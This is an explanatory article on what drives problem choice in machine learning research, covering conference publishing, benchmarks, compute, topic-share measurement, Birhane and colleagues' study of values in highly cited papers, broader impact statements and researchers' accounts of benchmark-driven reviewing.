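# What Drives the Choice of Research Problems in Machine Learning, and How It Affects Safety Research

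## What problem choice means and how it is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs by fitting them to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Problem choice is a researcher's or team's decision to work on one question rather than another. In machine learning, these decisions affect which methods improve and which applications appear. They also affect which dangers researchers study, since much of the research on preventing harm from AI systems comes from people trained in machine learning.

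Interest in problem choice is older than machine learning. Zuckerman (2008) points out in *The Other Merton Thesis* that Robert Merton's monograph on science in seventeenth-century England dealt with shifts of interest among the sciences and problem choice within them, but that readers mostly remembered the part on Puritanism.

The definition includes only problems that a researcher "could have taken up". A university group with eight chips cannot train the world's largest model, so its not doing so does not count as a choice. An outside observer cannot tell whether a group rejected a problem or never had the option of working on it.

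People also disagree about how much researchers choose their problems. The scientists and engineers in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020) described weighing how important a question was to their field and how well it fitted their own skills, resources and priorities. One earth scientist said she was dating the earliest volcanic rocks of what is now Yellowstone because such eruptions had played a part in major extinctions and the project suited her group. 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don’t Choose Their Specialty* (2026), a blog post by a former researcher turned science journalist, describes a less deliberate process. In that account, people applying for postdoctoral jobs look for positions where they are qualified enough and might have useful contacts, and interest in the specific topic comes "at best a distant third". Both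 accounts may well be right about different stages of a career.

### Motive, justification and pressure

Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper on reducing the memory needed by a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. She picked the project because her supervisor had some half-finished code and the lab owned only four suitable chips. In her introduction, she writes that hospitals can't run such models on their own machines because the models need too much memory. The conference she has in mind also accepts papers on language models more readily than papers on her previous topic.

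Her motive, her stated justification and the pressure on her choice are separate facts, and knowing one does not tell us the other two. Her justification can differ from her original motive without being dishonest, because hospitals may really have this problem and she may have come to care about it while writing.

A pressure is anything that makes some choices of problem more rewarding than others, whether in accepted papers, jobs, grants or affordable experiments. It can change a field even if no researcher chooses a problem because of it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on how AI research and peer review shape each other, cites work by Smaldino and McElreath on how selection by publication can spread weaker research practices without deliberate misconduct. Selection can spread topics in the same way. Suppose one professor loves a subject that reviewers favour, another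 loves a subject they mark down, and neither considers reviewers when choosing what to study. The professor with the favoured subject publishes more and places more students, who go on to train their own. Twenty years later the favoured subject is larger, even though everyone in it may have chosen it out of curiosity.

### How the field publishes

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The three large general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers who work on language also publish at ACL (the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics), and those who work on images also publish at CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition). A conference paper in machine learning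 is a finished publication, whereas in most sciences it reports work in progress. Universities and companies consider these papers when they hire.

Authors submit anonymous papers by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers, most of whom write papers for the same conferences, score and comment on each paper. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290 (24.52%). ICLR (2026) reported that its 2026 conference received 19,525 valid submissions, of which authors withdrew 5,042. It also reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews.

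Many authors also post a preprint, a version that no reviewer has approved, on the free server arXiv, often months before the conference decides. Researchers can therefore learn about a method before it is reviewed, although most of the formal credit comes after review. Journals play a minor role, though NeurIPS (2026) made room at its December meeting for 88 papers from three journals.

### Benchmarks and compute

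A benchmark is a shared dataset or task with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. A simple one might consist of 10,000 photographs with the correct label for each, and the score would be the percentage of photographs a program labels correctly. Because everyone runs the same test, a reviewer can quickly see whether a new method beats the old ones. Reviewers can't compare methods this quickly on a question that has no benchmark.

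Compute is the processing power that people use to train or run models. Researchers count it in chips, usually graphics processors, or in arithmetic operations. For language models a common rule of thumb puts the training cost at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text then needs

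6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

A modern chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 83 hours to complete the training run, and eight such chips would take a little over ten hours. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would require a hundred times the computation, which would take the same eight chips six weeks. A research project usually needs many training runs.

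The number of chips in a laboratory indicates what its members could attempt, though a chip from five years ago does far less work than a new one. The number of operations measures how much computation was used to train a particular model, but published totals often leave out the trial runs before the final one.

### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so researchers infer it from traces.

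One method is annotation, in which people read papers closely and label what they find. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) did this with 100 highly cited papers. Usually two readers label some of the same papers to check that they agree. They label the paper's stated justification and the properties it presents as desirable, such as performance or novelty. But authors write submissions to win over reviewers, as Birhane and colleagues note. The labels are therefore good evidence of what authors believe their community values, but only weakly indicate why they began the work.

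Counting studies cover far more papers in much less depth. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) collected 80,814 papers that NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and CVPR accepted between 2017 and 2025. Software picked out key phrases from titles and authors' keywords, then merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model". Researchers can use such data to compute a topic share, the fraction of a set of papers that a study assigns to a topic.

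A topic's measured share of papers depends on the rule used to assign papers to topics. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban count 3,720 papers with a key phrase containing "language model", but only about 1,296 under the topic label "large language models". These counts are 19% and 6.5% of that year's 19,800 papers. Neither figure measures why researchers chose these topics, and Khanbayov and Kurban say that their analysis does not attribute causes.

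Some studies survey researchers about what influenced their choice of problem. For *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (1991), Rappa and Debackere mailed a questionnaire in February 1990 to people working on neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI. They received 720 completed copies, 38.4% of those presumed delivered. The quarter of respondents who had entered the field before it was respectable reported more influence from intellectual interest than later entrants did, and less from the opinions of leading researchers, the chance of recognition and the availability of funding.

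This evidence is rare and useful because it concerns the decision to enter the field, but it has two weaknesses. The pioneers were recalling a choice that had since turned out well, which makes curiosity an attractive explanation. Rappa and Debackere also found their respondents through publications from 1988 and 1989, so their questionnaire missed anyone who tried neural networks in 1970 and gave up.

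The wording of a question can also limit what the answers mean. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), 58% of the software engineering researchers who responded felt pressure to link their research to generative AI or to collaborate with AI researchers. This figure combines two kinds of pressure and does not measure how many respondents changed their research problem as a result.

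Interviews are the best source on how pressures reach individual researchers. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer scientists about leaderboards, the public rankings of models by benchmark score. All three participants who work on language said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models, while those in human-computer interaction and in privacy research reported no such expectation. Accounts like these can describe a mechanism in detail, but three are too few to establish how common it is. Interviewers also tend to meet the people who stayed in research. The blog 4gravitons describes the scientists a journalist talks to as "by and large survivors".

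When the sources disagree, there is no settled way to decide between them. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), a review of the literature across the sciences, lists the discrepancy between scientists' self-reported motivations and their observed behaviour among its open problems.

### The composition effect

A rising topic share looks like a crowd of researchers changing their minds, but it can happen when nobody does.

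In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers each publish one paper a year. Ten work on topic A and 90 on other things, so A's share is 10%. Over the next five years, 100 new researchers arrive, and half of them start on A. The original 100 continue as before.

| | Papers on A | Other papers | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 researchers, at the start | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The same 100, five years later | 10 | 90 | 10% |
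| 100 newcomers | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Whole field, five years later | 60 | 140 | 30% |

A's share has tripled although nobody has switched topics. This is a composition effect, a change in a field's mix of topics caused by who enters or leaves. It would be wrong to explain this by saying that established researchers chased a trend. The newcomers did choose a problem, but they were choosing a starting point, often on a supervisor's advice, and had little to abandon. Changes in output can also distort shares. If nobody had arrived and the ten people on A had begun to write four papers a year each, A's share would have reached 40 out of 130 papers, or 31%.

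The effect could be very large in machine learning. Khanbayov and Kurban count 2,445 accepted papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. If everyone who published in 2017 had kept publishing at the same rate, their papers would make up only about an eighth of the 2025 total. Rappa and Debackere's neural-network survey gives a rough idea of how much entry contributed to an earlier boom, in which the field grew from a few hundred researchers to several thousand. Among the academics who joined late, about 54% had started working on neural networks as students. The rest already had their final degree and close to nine years of professional experience on average, so they had presumably switched from other work. Entry and switching therefore contributed roughly similar amounts.

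Separating them properly requires following the same people over time. Gautheron (2023) did this for physicists and found that the effort needed to learn a new area influenced how they redirected their research. Martialay, in *Advancing the Science of Science*, describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found that few scientists move far from their original focus. If machine learning researchers are similar, newcomers should account for much of any fast change. Changes in conference rules also complicate measurement. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions and new authors to one, which will probably reduce the weight of newcomers in later counts.

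### The publication filter

Studies that count or annotate papers mostly use published ones, and often the highly cited ones. These samples reflect what researchers chose to work on, but also what reviewers accepted and readers cited.

Acceptance rates differ by topic. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Across 146 topics, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images. For 2026, it also compared ten fast-growing topics, such as language-model agents, with ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking, such as convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. Acceptance rates averaged 32.5% for the fast-growing topics and 24.6% for the established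 ones.

Suppose researchers split evenly, submitting 1,000 papers on growing topics and 1,000 on declining ones. At those acceptance rates, the conference accepts 325 and 246, so growing topics make up 57% of the published papers but only 50% of what researchers chose. Suppose also that a study samples only highly cited papers, and that 10% of the accepted papers on growing topics qualify, compared with 5% of those on declining topics (invented figures, unlike the acceptance rates). The sample then contains about 33 papers on growing topics and 12 on declining ones, so growing topics make up 73% of it.

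Xu and colleagues cannot tell whether the growing topics attracted better papers. Acceptance rates still differed by topic among papers with the same score. For papers scoring about 5 on the ten-point scale in 2026, the median gap in acceptance between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. The published share overstates how many people chose the growing topics, whether reviewers were recognising quality or following fashion.

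ICLR makes even rejected papers public once reviewing ends, so a study can compute topic shares from submissions rather than accepted papers alone. This avoids the effect of reviewers' selection but still misses projects that failed before anyone wrote them up.

How much that omission matters depends on how often different kinds of project fail, which is very hard to learn from papers. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, treating two chemicals in the same article as a link. They found that 85.8% of links repeated one already in the literature. The abstracts can't show whether this is because scientists prefer safe projects or because they attempt risky ones that fail and go unpublished, but Foster and colleagues think both happen.

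Foster and colleagues could not observe failed projects, so they calculated how often novel projects would have to succeed, relative to safe ones, to produce the same expected citations. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, and papers with a new link between known chemicals averaged 11.00, so projects seeking a new link would have to succeed 8.38/11.00 = 0.76 times as often as safe ones. Papers that introduced a new chemical averaged 12.90 citations, which gives a ratio of 0.65. Foster and colleagues judged that novel projects succeed less often than these ratios require, which would make the safe strategy rational for someone maximising citations. The ratios follow from their data, but their judgement about real success rates cannot be confirmed from published papers.

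## The reasons that machine learning papers give for their projects

Machine learning papers usually open with reasons for the work. They describe a problem, point out what earlier methods cannot do and announce an improvement. The most detailed study of these reasons is by Birhane and colleagues, whose final version appeared in 2022. They wanted to challenge the idea that machine learning is a neutral technical field whose effects depend on who uses the results. They examined which properties authors present as good in their own research and how often they connect their projects to a need outside the field.

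### Reading 100 papers line by line

The team sampled the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, and labelled over 3,500 sentences. The team recorded how the authors justified the project, which properties they presented as desirable, whether they discussed possible harm, and which institutions employed or funded them.

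A paper's chain of justification is the series of steps its authors use to explain why their project matters. The team graded each chain on four levels: no mention of a societal need, a need stated but not connected to the project, a need somewhat connected to it, and a need rigorously connected to it.

To identify values, the team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added others as they found them. They labelled ten papers together until they agreed on everything, then went through the full set with a list that grew to 75 labels. They merged some overlapping labels and reported 59 values.

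Two readers labelled each paper in a subset containing 40% of the papers. The team measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was .60 for the societal-need scale, .79 for the scale of negative impacts and .45 for the values in each paper. Readers gave the same answer on values 87% of the time, but chance would produce much of that agreement because most of the 75 values are absent from most papers. Readers agreed much more closely on which values were most common overall (.80 on a separate measure that also runs from 0 to 1), so the ranking of values is more reliable than the label on any one paper.

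### Grading one introduction

The doctoral student from the previous section, who is reducing the memory needed by a language model, might begin her paper like this:

> Language models need more memory than most single machines have. Earlier compression methods save memory but lose accuracy on long documents. We propose a method that halves memory use and matches the full model on three benchmarks.

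She justifies the method by saying that it uses less memory at equal accuracy, which improves on earlier compression methods. She gives no reason from outside the field and mentions no societal need, which places her justification at the lowest level on the scale.

If a researcher adds that the method could help hospitals, the paper moves up to the second level because she has named a need, even though she has not connected it to her work.

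Suppose she also explains that hospitals can't send patient records to outside servers, that their own machines typically have 48 gigabytes of memory, and that her method shrinks a useful model from 80 gigabytes to 40. A reader can now see how the method could help hospitals. But she hasn't shown that a lack of memory is what stops them from using these models, so the third level seems right.

To reach the fourth level, she would have to argue this point as carefully as a technical one. She might test the model on clinical notes, using the kind of machine hospitals own, and cite evidence that memory is a bigger obstacle than staffing or the law. Birhane and colleagues gave this top level to any discussion as detailed as those that papers usually give of technical implications, whether or not they found it convincing.

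The method and the code are identical in the first three versions, and only the wording moves the paper up the scale.

The values are easier to find. Her original three sentences express novelty ("new method"), efficiency ("halves memory use"), performance ("matches the full model"), quantitative evidence, and building on past work. A reader would probably add generalisation, because she tested on more than one benchmark. These are the six most common values in the study.

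### What the 100 papers contained

| What the authors wrote about a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Mentioned none | 68% |
| Stated one without connecting it to the project | 17% |
| Connected it somewhat | 11% |
| Connected it rigorously | 4% |

Ninety-eight percent of the papers did not mention any potential negative impact, including papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video. One paper discussed harm, and another mentioned the possibility. Birhane and colleagues also noticed that papers that mentioned real-world uses mostly did so in the introduction and rarely came back to them.

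The readers found performance in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. They did not find autonomy, justice or respect for persons in any paper, although they had looked for ethical principles from the start.

The small differences between the top values mean little, because the percentages depend on how the team grouped its labels. "Efficiency" combines eight labels, including speed, low cost and needing less labelled data, while novelty is a single label. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites 87% for performance. That figure comes from the 2021 preprint, which also listed 67 values instead of 59.

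Some labels also seem to reflect a paper's subject more than its authors' preferences. Among the randomly chosen examples in the appendix, a sentence about how the lower layers of a network detect simple features is labelled "simplicity", and one that only cites an earlier mathematical result about generalisation is labelled "generalisation". Such mistakes could shift a figure by several percentage points, but they could not produce the gap between 96% for performance and zero for justice.

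### Objections to the sample

Birhane and colleagues chose the 100 papers deliberately rather than at random, following a practice in qualitative research called purposive sampling, in which researchers pick the documents likely to be most informative. They argue that highly cited papers reflect and shape what the field values, and that the papers' short format forces authors to decide what to emphasise. They drew on two periods ten years apart to avoid picking up a passing trend.

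This is a good defence of the sample for studying influential papers, but it gives weaker support to claims about machine learning as a whole. According to the methods section, the analysis describes this set of papers, and future work would have to establish whether the findings generalise. The conclusion is worded less carefully and refers to "the discipline of ML" throughout.

Selecting papers by citations may also favour a certain way of writing. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) tried to measure how boldly authors describe their work, separately from its quality. They used a language model to extract the methods and results from each of 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. A language model then wrote 30 new abstracts per paper, each in the style of a different persona, such as a sleep-deprived doctoral student or the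 AI researcher Yann LeCun. Another model judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of the 30.

They turned these judgements into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength π and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

An abstract with a strength of 3 should win 75% of its comparisons with an abstract that has a strength of 1. When Qiu and colleagues split the 30 personas into two random halves and scored the papers with each half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.89.

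Qiu and colleagues found that papers whose abstracts put more stress on novelty, impact and broad applicability later received more citations, even after they controlled for the reviewers' evaluations. The papers in a highly cited sample may therefore mention novelty and generalisation more often than the average paper in the field. They may also mention societal need more often, in which case more than 68% of all papers would mention none. Qiu and colleagues did not measure societal need, so this last point is only a guess.

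Another objection is that basic research can benefit society without its authors saying so. Someone who invents a faster training algorithm may help thousands of later projects in medicine without ever mentioning medicine. NeurIPS accepts this reasoning. It states in its author checklist, reproduced in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), that it expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to particular applications.

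Birhane and colleagues complain that authors who invoke a social need almost never argue for it as rigorously as they argue for their technical claims. This criticism holds for the 17% of papers that state a need without connecting it to their project. It applies much less to the 68% that claim no social benefit, and it would be a mistake to treat those papers as useless to society.

### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked about impact

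The sample ends in 2019, the year before NeurIPS first required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers could write that it was not applicable if their work was very theoretical.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. About 10% of papers opted out, including 25% of theory papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The overall figure includes 45 of 74 short, ambiguous statements that Ashurst and colleagues judged to be opting out. Counting none of the 74 would have given 7%, and counting all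 of them would have given 11%.

To compare the space given to benefits and harms, they counted synonyms of "positive", which appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms of "negative", which appeared 3.6 times. They call this a crude proxy. The count misses, for example, an author's remark that a method could be used in healthcare, which is probably meant as a benefit.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. One researcher labelled the statements by hand and met regularly with the other two to discuss the labelling.

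| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Generalisability | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 12.7% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Labour | 6.3% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |
| Wider access to technology ("democratization") | 5.7% |

Bias and privacy are prominent in these statements, although such concerns were nearly absent from the 100 highly cited papers. But the most common theme is efficiency, and generalisability and accuracy also appear. Even when the conference asked about consequences for society, many authors replied with the technical properties they would have praised anyway. Some described only benefits, and others added a brief caveat at the end, such as a sentence about military use. In 9% of the statements, the authors indicated that their work had no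 foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical.

Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. Nearly half had finished their statement in under an hour, and most of the others had needed no more than two.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist. Authors must now say whether they discuss positive and negative societal impacts, and explain why if they do not. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theory paper, reports no known direct path from the work to any specific impact, beyond the generic effects of progress in learning theory. ICML still requires an impact statement, but its template supplies a stock sentence that authors may copy word for word if they see nothing to highlight. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper on AI agents that build their own tools, still contains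 the template's instructions where the statement should be. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), also includes a question on negative societal impact.

### From stated reasons to motives

The 96% figure does not show that researchers choose projects in order to improve performance. Birhane and colleagues do not need it to show this, because they treat text written to persuade reviewers as a guide to what the community values. However, their abstract calls the text a "justification for their choice of project", which readers can easily take to mean the reason for the choice.

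If nearly all authors present performance as desirable, that value can't explain why one worked on speech and another on images, since both would have praised performance whichever topic they had chosen. At most, it could explain why they chose these projects over others that nobody published at NeurIPS.

Almost none of the papers in the highly cited sample discussed harm, but in 2020 about 90% of accepted papers included an impact statement of some substance. The two samples differ, but the new rule requiring these statements is the most likely cause of most of the change, since researchers had not switched to projects with more social consequences within a year. The earlier silence may have had as much to do with what researchers thought belonged in a conference paper as with what they cared about.

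*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it followed individual projects over time. Reviewers at ICLR can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. For 446 submissions that were later posted or submitted elsewhere, they compared the ICLR version with the later one.

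| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions |
|---|---|
| None visible | 217 |
| Mainly wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Authors changed the research itself in 17% of cases. Two thirds of the 229 papers with any relevant change had changed mainly in wording. One author told Nishi and colleagues that they had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. Another had rewritten an introduction to suit computer scientists, and described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

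The study is limited because only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, and it misses anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, whose choice of problem was affected most. Flags also arrive after most of the work is done, so authors who ignore one may still remember it when they choose their next project. But the study establishes that authors often revise the reasons they give without changing the research.

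Qiu and colleagues found that abstracts became much bolder after 2023, and they attribute most of the rise to authors using language models to help them write. Their evidence is that, among papers from 2024 and 2025, those with bolder abstracts also showed more signs of AI-written text. This correlation could also arise because ambitious authors use these tools more. But if Qiu and colleagues are right, a recent abstract partly reflects how a language model writes, so it is weaker evidence of what its authors believe than an abstract from 2009.

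The values stated in papers still support the weaker conclusion that researchers face pressure to choose projects where they can demonstrate an improvement. Researchers who write their papers knowing that reviewers reward performance presumably know this when they choose projects too. Their papers can't show how strongly they respond to that pressure.

### Company ties and the claim about power

Birhane and colleagues also draw a more political conclusion. They argue that authors define and apply the leading values in ways that centralise power, meaning that the results disproportionately benefit those who are already powerful. They connect this to the growing presence of companies in their sample, which they measured in two ways.

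| | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author at a company | 24% | 55% |
| At least one author at a Big Tech company | 13% | 47% |
| Any tie to a company, through an author or funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any tie to Big Tech, through an author or funding | 21% | 66% |

"Big Tech" is a list of 15 companies that includes Google, Microsoft, Huawei and OpenAI. The study's introduction puts the first and fourth rows side by side, which could wrongly suggest that the 66% is part of the 55%. Subtracting the first row from the third gives the share of papers tied to a company only by funding, which was 21% in the earlier period and 24% in the later one. Nearly all the growth in company ties therefore came from authors who worked at companies. With only about fifty papers in each period, one paper changes a figure by about two percentage points, but the increases in company ties are much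 too large for that to matter. The figures cover only highly cited papers, and broader counts of industry authorship give lower shares.

The argument about power goes value by value. Authors measure performance on very large datasets, which favours institutions that can afford to collect and process them. They also average correctness over all cases, giving each the same weight. Suppose a diagnostic program is right for 96% of 950 patients from a majority group and 60% of 50 patients from a minority group. Its overall accuracy is

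(0.96 × 950 + 0.60 × 50) / 1,000 = 94.2%.

A rival program that is right for 94% of both groups scores 94.0% overall and loses, although most people would think it fairer. Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of alternatives to equal weighting in the papers they read. They seem right that a definition that looks technical can contain a social choice, and this point doesn't depend on any claim about companies.

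The claim that these values centralise power is harder to support, and efficiency is the best test of it. Of the papers, 84% present efficiency as a benefit, but only 15% of those also present needing few resources as one. Many gave evidence that efficiency allows larger models or datasets, and none gave evidence that it helps communities with few resources. Birhane and colleagues compare this to Jevons's paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently often leads people to use more of it in total. They conclude that valuing efficiency helps the most powerful organisations to scale up.

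Some authors say instead that their work could help people with less computing power. In the 2020 impact statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, one group wrote that their faster method would let researchers analyse large datasets without a high-performance computing cluster. Another hoped that volunteers could pool their computers to train models at a scale otherwise available only to large corporations. Only 5.7% of the statements mentioned wider access of this kind, and they do not show that access actually widened. Similarly, whether the 100 papers mention small laboratories does not show whether those laboratories benefit.

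Both sides could be right. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed to train a model to a tenth. A university group with eight chips can now train a model that used to require 80, and a company with 10,000 chips can train one that used to require 100,000. The university can do experiments it couldn't do before, but the company still has 1,250 times as much compute. If the company also responds to the saving by buying more chips, as in Jevons's paradox, the gap grows. Whether efficiency centralises power depends on whether power comes from being able to train a useful model at all or from having the largest one.

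Birhane and colleagues describe the company figures as "consistent with" values that centralise power, and leave claims about causes to others. This caution is justified because universities also care about performance and efficiency, and researchers might have praised both just as often if no company had published at NeurIPS. One way to find out would be to compare the values in papers with and without company ties. Measuring who adopts efficient methods, and what they gain, would test the claim about power more directly.

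### Labelling papers from after 2019

Six people took more than a year to read 100 papers, and Birhane and colleagues doubted that software could do the same work. They argued that authors often express values subtly and that automatic methods mostly pick up the values that are easy to spot. They tested simple classifiers that identify values from the words in a sentence, and scored them by F1, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifiers scored about 0.5 or less on most values. They scored above 0.75 on performance, accuracy and "state of the art", because authors express these in a small set of standard terms.

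Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, had more success after reducing the list to ten broader values. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built word lists that reached F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88, then applied the lists to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. In the AI subfields, emphasis on seven of the ten values increased over the decade. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that AI researchers learned to state their values more clearly, which is a claim about how they wrote, not what they worked on.

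They also asked language models to do the labelling, and the word lists did better on at least five values. That result is probably out of date, since they finished the work in 2024 and models have improved a lot since then. Labelling with a model is also cheap. *NLP for Social Good* (2025) used a small OpenAI model to sort 47,078 papers on language processing into areas such as healthcare, education and misinformation for about $12. But those labels record only a paper's topic, so a paper on reading medical notes could count as healthcare even if it never explains whom it would help.

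Researchers have continued to annotate stated reasons by hand in narrower areas. For *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026), two experts labelled the motives and goals stated in papers on multilingual language processing and on languages with little available data, and assessed how well the evidence supports those goals. They agreed on more than 90% of labels. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) examined why researchers in medical imaging use or avoid foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. They found detailed justifications on both sides. These justifications concern the choice of a tool, which a researcher may well make after settling on the problem.

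None of this later work applies the four-level scale to NeurIPS or ICML papers from after 2019, so the 68% figure has no direct update. A language model could now grade every paper from both conferences cheaply. Checking its grades would be harder, because the trained readers who used the scale agreed with each other only at a kappa of .60. When the model's grade differed from a reader's, it would often be unclear which was wrong.

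## Benchmarks, peer review and careers in researchers' own accounts

Performance was the most common value in the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read. Researchers' own accounts help explain how valuing performance could affect which problems they choose. A benchmark turns a broad question into a task with a score, reviewers can quickly see whether one score beats another, and accepted papers help people get jobs. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to choose questions that have benchmarks.

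Most of the evidence comes from two studies of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of machine learning that deals with human language. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 26 researchers, conducted between November 2022 and May 2023. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 active authors from May and June 2022. The survey closed five months before ChatGPT came out and the interviews began in the month of its release, so both are now partly historical.

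### From a question to a score

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark includes a dataset, a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the problem is to name the digit in an image, so anyone can start work on it without deciding what would count as an answer.

By contrast, a researcher asking whether language models help patients understand a diagnosis would have to decide which patients to recruit, what "understand" means and how long the understanding should last. These decisions might take months, and a reviewer could object to any of them.

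Benchmarks did not always have this role. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that NLP used to be a small community in which "everybody knew each other". DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, gave what one researcher called "patient money" that required no deliverables. People showed their systems in small demonstrations, and colleagues judged the systems by whether a machine had done such a thing before.

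According to the interviewees, this changed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as statistical methods displaced hand-written rules and the field grew. After the release of the Penn Treebank in 1993, researchers began competing to improve their results on it. One interviewee also credited Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001 and wanted grant holders to report metrics every year. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* likewise gives DARPA much of the credit for making shared tasks the norm in AI. Elsewhere in machine learning, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), graduate student David Aha made several datasets widely available through a repository at UCI.

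Funders therefore played a large part in establishing benchmarks. So did the field's growth, because researchers who no longer knew each other needed another way to tell whose methods worked.

### How reviewers treat a better score

Gururaja and colleagues report that a benchmark improvement was the only kind of result their interviewees didn't have to justify to reviewers. One interviewee said the immediate goal of a typical paper was to get "another 2%" and the bold figure in the results table, which conventionally marks the best score. An author who asks a new question has to persuade reviewers that the question matters and that her method is sound before they consider her results.

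Some interviewees thought that reviewers favour incremental work because they have a stake in current methods. One said that anyone who tries to break with those methods will get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". A more common complaint was that the field had grown so fast that most reviewers were junior. Reviewers with little experience and many papers to read probably rely more on benchmark scores, although Gururaja and colleagues did not examine any reviews to check this.

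Reviewers clearly also accept work that doesn't improve benchmark scores. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 31% of respondents had recently worked on interpretability and analysis (explaining how models produce their outputs), and 27% on resources and evaluation. All respondents had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They could list several subfields, so some may have published mainly in another one, but this is unlikely to fully explain such high percentages.

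A benchmark score can be easy to review but mean little. Suppose an old method answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and a new one answers 910. Exactly one method is right on 80 of the questions, the new one on 45 and the old one on 35. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly a third of the time, so a reviewer who sees only the scores of 90% and 91% cannot tell whether the improvement is real. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, cites research showing that the choice of test set often decides which model looks best, and evidence that changing the random numbers used in training can shift a score by more than a reported gain.

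### From accepted papers to jobs

There is less evidence on how papers lead to jobs, and neither Michael and colleagues nor Gururaja and colleagues studied hiring decisions. Of the researchers Michael and colleagues surveyed, 89% called their job "publication-oriented", as did 62% of those in industry, so papers evidently matter to their employers. But the survey covered only people who had published recently, so it overstates how common such jobs are among everyone trained in machine learning.

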